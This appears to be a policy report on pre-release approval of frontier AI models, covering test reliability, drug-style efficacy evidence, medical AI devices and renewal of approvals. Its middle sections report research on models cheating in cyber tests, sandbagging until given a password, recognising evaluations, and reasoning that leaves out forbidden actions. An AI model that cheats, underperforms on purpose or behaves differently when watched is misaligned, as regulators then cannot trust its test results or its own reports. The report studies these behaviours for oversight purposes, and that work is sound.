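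The approval formula is useful even when its inputs are uncertain, because the regulator may need only a rough range. With a threshold of 1 percent and a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones, a pass is enough whenever the initial chance of danger is below about 8 percent. If experts' estimates for Plover run from 1 to 5 percent, a pass justifies approval under any of them. If the estimates run from 2 to 30 percent, some are above the 8 percent limit, so the formula cannot determine whether to approve Plover, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

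## Whether test results predict behaviour after release

The calculations behind an approval threshold assume that a test measures what a model will do after release. Suppose a model fails at every simulated attack it attempts and refuses every dangerous request. These results could still mislead a regulator if the testers brought out too little of the model's ability or set tasks unlike real use. They could also mislead if the model recognised the test and behaved differently, or if it cheated or deliberately underperformed.

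### Weak elicitation and unrealistic tasks

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, which observed that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with a better set-up. A low score may therefore reflect the tools and instructions as much as the model's ability.

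Faults in the test can also hide a model's ability. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, the records of what models did during tests. Staff found refusals and problems with tools, either of which can lower a score even when the model has the skill. Testers don't always have enough time to find such faults and repeat the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

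Unrealistic tasks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A test against a simulated company with weak defences can overstate the danger, and a multiple-choice test can understate it if the model would reveal more in a long conversation.

Developers often test a new model on prompts that caused trouble for earlier ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well such prompts forecast changes in misbehaviour after release. When the actual rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance.

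### How often models recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes it look safer than it is. Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of three big developers did better than its predecessors.

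These figures measure what models can do when someone asks them directly, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's own traffic.

OpenAI's researchers found a wider gap with GPT-5.2. The model classified as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every group of ordinary tests, but only 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues think the model relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

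Evidence on how models change their behaviour when they recognise a test is more mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment on how far models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers repeated the test with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell sharply in almost every model. This is good evidence that telling models they are being evaluated changes their behaviour, but an explicit note may affect a model more than its own suspicion does.

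*SayDo* (2026) examined whether models controlling simulated robots suspected, without being prompted, that they were being tested. In hazardous tasks, the models' written reasoning suggested such suspicion in 19 percent of runs that needed a single reply and 6 percent of runs in which the robot acted step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs in which it voiced suspicion and 39 percent of the others. But the tasks that raised suspicion may have been easier to refuse, and suspicion had no systematic effect on the outcome across the study.

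### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. A model can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive anyone. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI published results for five frontier models, all of which had tried to cheat.

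The tests were capture-the-flag challenges with rules on what the models could do. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor then read the transcripts and flagged attempts, and AISI compared its output with cases that staff had identified by hand. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

| Model | Share of runs with an attempt to cheat |
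|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss attempts. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter more.

An attempt to cheat inflates a model's score only if it succeeds and the testers count the result. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them. NIST reported in late 2025 that successful cheating appeared relatively rare on most benchmarks in US government tests, while attempts were much more common.

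When cheating succeeds, testers have to decide how to count it. Suppose Plover completes 50 of 100 tasks but cheats on 12 of those 50. Its score is 50 percent if the testers count the 12 as successes, 38 percent if they count them as failures, and 43 percent (38 of 88) if they discard them. A regulator with a limit of 40 percent would reach different decisions depending on the rule. Plover might have solved some of the 12 tasks honestly without the shortcut, so counting them as failures could understate its ability and isn't necessarily the cautious choice. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the tasks again.

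METR (2026) faced this problem on a much larger scale when it estimated the length of software task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

### Deliberate underperformance

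A model that deliberately underperforms on tests, or "sandbags", looks less dangerous than it is. It might sandbag to pursue its own goals, or because a dishonest developer trained it to fail certain tests. Researchers have mostly studied sandbagging in models they trained to do it, so the evidence shows how hard it is to detect but not how common it is.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between two teams from AISI and its research partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three were harmless but had unusual behaviours meant to confuse investigators. The second team had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It identified one of the underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly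 classified all three harmless models as underperforming on purpose.

The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. A regulator relying on this team would have missed a dishonest developer and wrongly suspected honest ones.

### Checks before release

Training was nevertheless the most useful technique in the contest. A single worked example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a regulator, whose aim is to learn what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals may resist this training better than one that underperforms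 until given a password. Training on a different test did not work reliably, so testers would need a good example for each ability that worries them.

Reading transcripts helps with both cheating and faulty tests, but people cannot read enough of them. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain successful cheating and staff read 50 at random, they have about a 60 percent chance of missing all 10. NIST recommends using AI tools to help search the transcripts. These tools also need checking, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes joint work with AISI on how to build and validate them.

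Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also an incomplete record. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of its cheating cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 percent of its own.

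Testers with enough access can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights and found that each had an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions did not mention being tested, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which ones did.

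If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to follow a coding convention more often in tests than in ordinary use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, its rate of following the convention still differed by 7 percentage points between the two settings.

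Researchers can also alter the internal signal and observe how the model's behaviour changes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave. Before accepting a test that found no misbehaviour, a regulator could ask for a comparison of the model's behaviour with and without such a change, although this requires access that most outside testers lack. Strong alterations can also damage a model, and one model that Heidari and colleagues studied began returning empty answers.

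Withholding test questions, as with DualChem, stops developers from training on the answers, but a model can still recognise a test. GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's private tests almost as reliably as public ones. Private tests can also be flawed. NIST found that models had exploited loopholes in a partly private set of cybersecurity tasks.

More realistic tasks can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the surrounding scenario. Testers who build an elaborate imitation company may therefore gain little if they ask the model to do something no employee would do.

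### Forecasts that later use can check

The most realistic test prompts are requests people have already made to a model. OpenAI's researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then repeated the count on real conversations after release. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests at a rate within 2.6 times that for real ones.

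For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the older prompts. They were worse at estimating the rate itself. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for how often the model passed off a calculation as a web search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

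Williams and colleagues accept that the method, like a small sandbox trial, can miss rare disasters. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

Outside testers usually can't see a developer's private chat data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead made forecasts from a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for failures involving longer tasks and tool use as for other failures. A regulator concerned with AI agents would therefore need recent private data, and could perhaps get access to it by supervising the simulation at the developer's offices.

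Comparing forecasts with early use comes too late to prevent harm during that use, but it can inform later decisions, such as whether to expand access from one bank to a million people, or how far to trust the same developer's forecasts for its next model. OpenAI says its simulations have already informed some of its deployment decisions.

### Does unreliable testing make approval pointless?

A sceptic could argue that approval based on such tests is expensive and does not show whether a model will be safe after release. The main premise, from *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), is that a frontier model's behaviour depends on the context in which someone measures it. The paper cites OpenAI research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also increased models' situational awareness, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.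 If a dangerous model can recognise every test and behave well in it, it will pass as often as a safe one, and more tests of the same kind will not help distinguish them.

This argument is much weaker for bad test results than for clean ones. If Plover breaks into an imitation power company without cheating, it has that ability, whatever it believed about the test. Misbehaviour by a model that suspects a test is also a serious warning. In one *SayDo* run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. A regulator that acted only on bad results would still stop some dangerous releases.

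A clean result can be useful too if the regulator knows roughly how wrong it might be. Suppose Marlow forecasts that Plover will give a certain kind of harmful advice in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, and that its worst past forecast was 21 times too low. The regulator should allow for 42 in every 100,000. If the limit is 100, Marlow can release the model even if this forecast is as wrong as the worst one, but Marlow would need better evidence to meet a limit of 10. The next error could be larger than any so far, but the regulator can at least base its margin on past errors.

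Other evidence can also make up for an unreliable test. METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, but it concluded from OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model was not far beyond its rivals and would not fully automate AI research. This judgement was reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's figures, and METR cautioned that the public should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

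The sceptic has a stronger case about models that hide their intentions, because nobody has a dependable error rate for detecting them. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, including a practice round, and say they cannot estimate such a rate. Better results might not be reassuring either. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly comforting because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to conceal them.

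Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. A regulator should be able to do the same without abandoning the review. It could disregard Plover's good behaviour in tests and require Marlow to base its safety case on the model's lack of dangerous abilities or on safeguards.

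## Whether a regulator should also require evidence of efficacy

So far, the regulator reviewing Plover has asked only how much harm the model could do. Drug regulators also ask for evidence that a product works, and since 1962 US law has required companies to provide it before selling a new drug. People disagree about whether AI developers should have to do the same, mainly because a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

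### What efficacy means in drug law

Efficacy is a product's ability to do what its maker claims. A drug company chooses what to claim for its drug, but the US drug statute requires the FDA to refuse to approve the drug unless there is substantial evidence that it has the claimed effect when people use it as the proposed label directs.

If a label says that a daily pill lowers blood pressure in adults, the company has to show that effect, at that dose, in adults. Its trials would not be evidence that the pill works in children or prevents migraines. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* points out that the pill doesn't have to be better than the drugs already on sale.

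### Why Congress added it to safety

A medicine that doesn't work can kill people even if it isn't poisonous. In the 1930s, an American company sold Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and a plant called horsetail, as a cure for diabetes. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. When the FDA seized the product, the law banned false claims only if the seller intended to defraud, and the seller produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still ruled that the seller had not meant to defraud anyone, and Banbar stayed on sale until Congress changed the law in 1938.

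The 1938 law required evidence of safety, but a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not respond within 60 days. Much of the evidence was poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that companies gave samples to doctors, who wrote back that they had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

Senator Estes Kefauver exposed this in hearings that began in the late 1950s as an inquiry into drug prices. Companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, so senators asked how good the research was. According to Junod, a former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that most research fails, but said the trouble was that companies "market so many of their failures".

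Thalidomide gave Kefauver the votes he needed, although the disaster concerned the drug's safety, not its efficacy, and the FDA had never approved it. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused approval because the safety data were inadequate. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts that the company had nevertheless sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and that 17 children in the United States were born with deformities linked to it. Congress passed the 1962 amendments unanimously. The FDA explains the reasoning behind them as the principle that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective, which Banbar had already shown.

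The efficacy requirement also covered drugs approved since 1938, and thirty panels of experts reviewed the evidence for them. A company that wanted a hearing before losing its approval had to offer well-controlled studies. By the end of 1971, the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests and found none with enough data to justify a hearing. This suggests that companies seldom ran good trials when nobody required them to. It does not show that most older medicines were useless, because the panels had already doubted the drugs in question.

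### A model with no single use

Marlow might sell Curlew for "writing, coding and research", but customers will also ask it about divorce law and chest pain. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test. If the regulator judged Curlew only on the uses Marlow advertises, it would have almost nothing to check.

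Testing every use would be impossible. Prasad and Makary, the former FDA officials who argued for a single drug trial, estimate that one trial costs $30 million to $150 million. Even at the lowest price, testing Curlew for 40 uses in three groups of people would cost $3.6 billion, and customers would find new uses in the meantime. Prasad and Makary would also keep the option of requiring more than one trial for a drug whose mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific", and that description fits a chatbot too.

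An average score across many tasks would not solve the problem, because a model that writes excellent summaries can still give bad medical advice. Averages can also hide differences in how well a model works for different groups of people. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites medical software that misjudged Black patients' needs because it relied on past spending on their care. The FDA checks whether a product meets its maker's claims, so a product could meet a claim about average accuracy and still fail one group badly.

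The AI Now Institute concludes that drug-style approval best suits AI applications, which companies sell for a known purpose. For the underlying models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. It would still require developers to document their models, including the training data, so that others can assess the applications built on them. These findings grew out of a meeting of experts who did not always agree, according to the institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*

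### Should officials or buyers judge the benefit?

The best argument for requiring evidence of efficacy is that companies would have to find out what their products do. The AI Now Institute draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. Attack exercises don't provide this evidence because they test for weaknesses, and a product could withstand every attack and still be useless. The institute expects that some kinds of AI product would struggle to meet an efficacy requirement because nobody has a sound method for confirming their benefits.

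Most US federal proposals from 2026 leave buyers to judge efficacy. OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's framework and the Senate leaders' draft all concentrate on severe risks. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to considering benefit, because its licensed evaluators would weigh a model's catastrophic risk against its expected benefits, though these are only forecasts.

A regulator has good reason to let buyers judge whether a model works. A programmer who tries Plover will know within a week whether its code runs, and can cancel the subscription if it doesn't. An agency with few experts should spend their time on dangerous models, because a dangerous chatbot could help someone attack a power company, while a useless one wastes some money. Developers also replace their models so often that a long efficacy trial could end after the product had left the market.

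Buyers cannot always tell whether a product works. Banbar's customers thought they were getting better, and a hospital may not learn for years that its software missed a cancer. Buyers may also have little reason to care. An employer who uses Tern's tool to rank job applicants saves time even if the tool wrongly rejects some of them, and those applicants had no say in the purchase.

A middle view is to require evidence of benefit only where the risk is high. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that the general-purpose model be approved first and that, in high-risk areas, the regulator already overseeing the field then approve each application separately. This is the most convincing position because it would require a trial for cancer software but not for a meal planner. Its weakness is that companies can describe their products as low-risk. If Marlow sells Curlew as a writing aid and thousands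 of people ask it about chest pain, the regulator should consider that use.

### How AI medical devices reach the US market

Regulators already approve individual applications of medical AI, and the evidence they require depends on the risk. A company normally uses one of three routes. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization* counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026.

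| Route | Type of device | What the company must show | AI devices listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, similar to a device already on sale | That the two are "substantially equivalent" | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | That it is reasonably safe and effective under suitable controls | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | Its own scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies | 21 |

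About 96 percent of the devices therefore reached the market by comparison with an existing product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the comparison covers intended use, technology and test performance. Such a comparison is sensible for a small improvement, but if each new device resembles the last one, the tenth may have little in common with the product that the FDA originally examined. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this "predicate creep", because the older device is known as the predicate.

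The clinical evidence for AI devices is often thin. RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of 903 such devices. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the manufacturer said it had done no clinical performance study.

The FDA has also cleared a device that uses a large language model to talk to patients. UpDoc, which helps adults manage their insulin, obtained 510(k) clearance in December 2025, and its maker announced this the following June, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). One part of the product talks with patients and records their blood sugar, meals and symptoms, while a separate part carries out dosing instructions that a physician has set, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*. The FDA could assess the device because its job is narrow, and the clearance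 is not evidence that the same language model would be good at other medical tasks, such as diagnosing a rash.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a broader approach to generative AI, modelled loosely on how physicians train. A company would first test its device on benchmarks and then confirm the device's performance in clinical use. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA would judge risk by how strongly a device directs a decision and how much harm a mistake could cause. The agency might also accept more monitoring after release in place of some study beforehand, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

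Many such devices will run on a model from another company. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering a voluntary master file on each of these models, to make the devices built on them easier to review. This would supply some of the documentation that the AI Now Institute wants, but only from developers who chose to provide it.

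### A trial in practice and a simulation

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a good example of efficacy evidence for AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the full results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, AI software estimated the risk, sent most scans to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas.

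Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was appreciably worse than the usual method, and found that it was not. Equally good screening with much less work benefits a health service short of radiologists.

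The result depends on the conditions of use, as it would for a drug. Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden, but usually only one does in the United States, so the software could not save as much work there. The trial also did not establish whether fewer women would die. It enrolled its first participants in 2021 and reported its full results almost five years later, which is far longer than most frontier models stay current.

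Microsoft's test of diagnosis was quicker and covered many more diseases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in Science in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases and could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

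These large differences show that the system can choose useful questions and reason from the answers better than the participating physicians. The emergency cases matter most here because a generalist would normally send a very hard case to a specialist. Prasad and Makary mention a similar problem in drug trials, where critics have faulted the FDA for letting companies compare new drugs with ones Americans no longer take.

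Unlike simulated patients, real patients may forget symptoms, refuse scans or leave before their results arrive. Only a trial in practice could show whether physicians would follow the system's advice, whether better diagnoses would lead to better treatment, and what would happen to misdiagnosed patients. Researchers could introduce the system in 20 of 40 emergency departments, chosen at random, and compare deaths and return visits between the two groups over the next month. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) argues for judging medical AI by patients' health, partly because hospitals and insurers may want to use it to improve their finances.

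### What a frontier developer could prove

A regulator could start by requiring evidence for the claims a developer chooses to make. If Marlow advertises that Curlew halves the time nurses spend on notes, it should have to show this in tests with nurses and real notes. The AI Now Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can already ask companies to support their advertising claims. However, Marlow could avoid the requirement by making only vague claims, such as that Curlew will "transform healthcare".

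A field trial makes sense when the claimed benefit is a reason to accept a serious risk. Suppose Marlow wants to release Plover because it helps security teams repair software before criminals attack. Marlow could give the model to 100 of 200 hospitals, chosen at random, and compare how quickly the two groups fix newly discovered software flaws. The trial could take three months, since researchers would not have to wait for a disease to develop, as they do in some medical trials.

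Safeguards are the part of a frontier model that best fits drug law's definition of efficacy, because they have a stated purpose. Marlow might claim that Curlew's filters stop people without laboratory training from getting useful help with a biological weapon. This claim specifies an effect, a population and the conditions of use. The regulator could test it on a secure site with harmless stand-in tasks, randomly assigning ten teams of novices to a version with filters and ten to a version without. If nine teams succeeded without filters and one succeeded with them, that would be good evidence that the filters work against novices, but it would not show that they stop a trained biologist.

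This is more useful to a regulator worried mainly about catastrophe than proof that Curlew writes good emails. It should be the minimum efficacy requirement for any model whose approval depends on its safeguards.

### When the same ability helps and harms

Plover's skill at finding flaws is useful to both a hospital's security team and a criminal. The regulator cannot leave the benefit of such a model entirely for buyers to judge, because it affects how much risk is acceptable. Under the formula for weighing benefit against harm, if the benefit is 1 and the possible loss is 99, the regulator should approve Plover only if its chance of being dangerous is below 1 percent. If the tests leave a 2.3 percent chance, the regulator should refuse. But if Marlow persuades officials that the benefit is 5, the limit rises to 4.8 percent and they should approve the release, even though the test results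 are the same and nobody has measured the benefit.

A developer that uses a benefit to justify a severe risk should therefore have to prove the benefit, counting only what the new model adds. If hospitals take 30 days to fix a flaw without AI, eight days with a model already on sale and six with the new model, Plover, then releasing Plover saves them two days, not 24.

The regulator can also approve some uses and refuse others. If giving Plover only to vetted security teams preserved 80 percent of its benefit and reduced the possible loss by 95 percent, the benefit would be 0.8 and the loss about 5, so the limit would rise to roughly 14 percent. The regulator could then approve a model with a 2.3 percent chance of being dangerous for those teams but not for the public.

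The FDA similarly approves a medicine for the uses on its label, but doctors may legally prescribe it for other uses. A security team could likewise lend its Plover account to someone outside the hospital. The 95 percent reduction would be realistic only if Marlow checked who was using each account and could cut off unauthorized users.

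## What an approval covers and when it must be renewed

If a regulator approves Plover for vetted security teams, it is approving a specific model with specific safeguards for those users. Marlow might change any of these the following week, so the approval has to define the product and specify which changes require Marlow to return to the regulator.

### Defining the approved product

A regulator could approve a model's weights, the model together with its safeguards, the service that customers use, or the model's use for a single purpose, such as repairing hospital software. The weights are the easiest to identify, because officials can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights file that changes if anyone alters even one number.

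However, the risk depends on how a model is deployed as well as on its weights. Curlew correctly answered 60 of 100 questions about hazardous laboratory work without its filters, but only two with them. Suppose the filters are separate programs on Marlow's servers, and Marlow can close the account of anyone who keeps trying to get past them. If Marlow published the weights for download, users could run them without filters or supervision, so the relevant score would be 60. The regulator could reasonably approve the service but not the download, even though the weights have the same fingerprint in both cases.

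In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry so that an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer them. Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, went to a small group of vetted defenders. An approval of the weights would have covered both products. An approval of the Fable 5 service would also have had to name Opus 4.8, because Anthropic could replace that model without changing Fable 5.

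Three days after the launch, the government imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 26 June the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

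*Certified Safe* (2024) presents the most detailed design for an approval system, modeled on the FAA's certification of new aircraft types. It treats the model itself as the product, but the regulator would also issue a "model deployment card" listing the conditions of use, and deploying the model under any other conditions would be illegal. This seems the right scope for a frontier model's approval, as long as the card specifies the safeguards, the permitted users and how they can access the model.

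### Changes that make test results out of date

A model can become more dangerous after its tests in several ways, and officials could detect some of them more easily than others.

| Change | Example | Could a regulator detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Marlow trains Plover on more examples of faulty software | Yes, if it can check the fingerprint of the version in use |
| New tools | Plover can now run programs on other computers | Usually in a public product, rarely inside the company |
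| Longer running time | Plover can work on a task for ten hours instead of one | Only if Marlow publishes the limit or opens its records |
| Weaker safeguards | Marlow loosens a filter that blocked harmless requests | Often, by regularly sending the same test requests through ordinary accounts |
| Better methods of use | Outsiders discover instructions that get more out of Plover | Yes, if it follows new research and repeats its tests |

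A fingerprint proves only that a file is unchanged. Marlow could show inspectors the approved file while sending customers' requests to another model. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. *Certified Safe* counts this kind of substitution among the problems that need much more work before approval could succeed.

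Evidence can become out of date when people find better ways to use a model, even if the developer changes nothing. Fable 5's weights had not changed since launch when the government acted, but officials had learned of a new way to use it. In such a case, a regulator should check how much the discovery adds to what other models can already do. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep those abilities from attackers.

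### A new approval for each material change

The simplest rule is to require a new approval for every material change, but it is difficult to decide which changes are material. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that the main rules leave much of that decision to developers. The EU's code of practice lists access to more tools and greater computing power at run time as examples of changes that can require an updated report, but the developer judges whether such a change has materially altered what the model can do. California and New York require developers to publish their own criteria.

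Small changes can add up to a large one even if none of them is big enough to require a report. Suppose Plover succeeds in 20 percent of simulated attacks, and Marlow must report any update that raises its success rate by at least five percentage points. Twelve monthly updates of three points each would raise the rate to 56 percent without Marlow having to report any of them. The regulator can prevent this by having Marlow compare each update with the last approved version instead of the previous month's.

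Requiring a new approval too often can also make products worse. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost of new assessments in Europe often leads manufacturers to sell medical AI that never changes, even though patients and clinical practice change. If the developer of a frontier model had to wait months for permission to repair a filter, attackers could exploit the gap in the meantime. *Certified Safe* would let the developer notify the regulator and make such repairs while the model stayed on sale. Both would then repeat some of the tests, depending on the size of the change.

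### A change plan approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets makers of medical AI change their products without a new FDA approval. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess the changes' effects.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (how reliably it recognises people with and without the disease). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developer also checked that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients.

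Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the FDA wants the plan to contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify. The plan is therefore not a general permission to improve the product. A manufacturer that departs from it needs a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

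Change plans would work better for updates to a frontier model's safeguards than for updates to its abilities. Marlow could agree to retrain Curlew's filters every week, as long as each new version stopped every attack in a fixed collection and Curlew still answered no more than two of the 100 hazardous questions. But if Marlow trained Curlew on thousands of chemistry papers, nobody could list in advance everything it might learn. Fibresolve has one job and a known measure of success, so its developer could predict much more precisely what an update should do.

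### Approval with conditions

A regulator can also approve a model for a small group and extend access as evidence accumulates, as in the staged trial of Curlew at a bank. The approval would state what Marlow must monitor and what would end the permission.

The US government set conditions of this kind for Anthropic, although no approval law required them. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the restrictions had ended because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

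As reported, these conditions would be hard to enforce because they contain no measurable limits. A more useful condition for Curlew would require Marlow to pause new accounts if its staff take more than an hour to act on a planted attack.

Monitoring also depends on how long a company keeps its records. Anthropic keeps customer traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. Keeping the traffic helps the company find attacks that span many requests, but investigators could miss the early stages of an attack that took several months to prepare.

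*Certified Safe* proposes that the developer and regulator periodically retest the model with the latest methods, instead of requiring regular renewal, because frontier models advance so quickly. Inspectors could also suspend or revoke the certificate. An expiry date would still be useful for models that stay on sale for years, because the developer would then have to show that the old evidence still holds, rather than officials having to find a reason to end the approval.

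### The "Certified Safe" schematic

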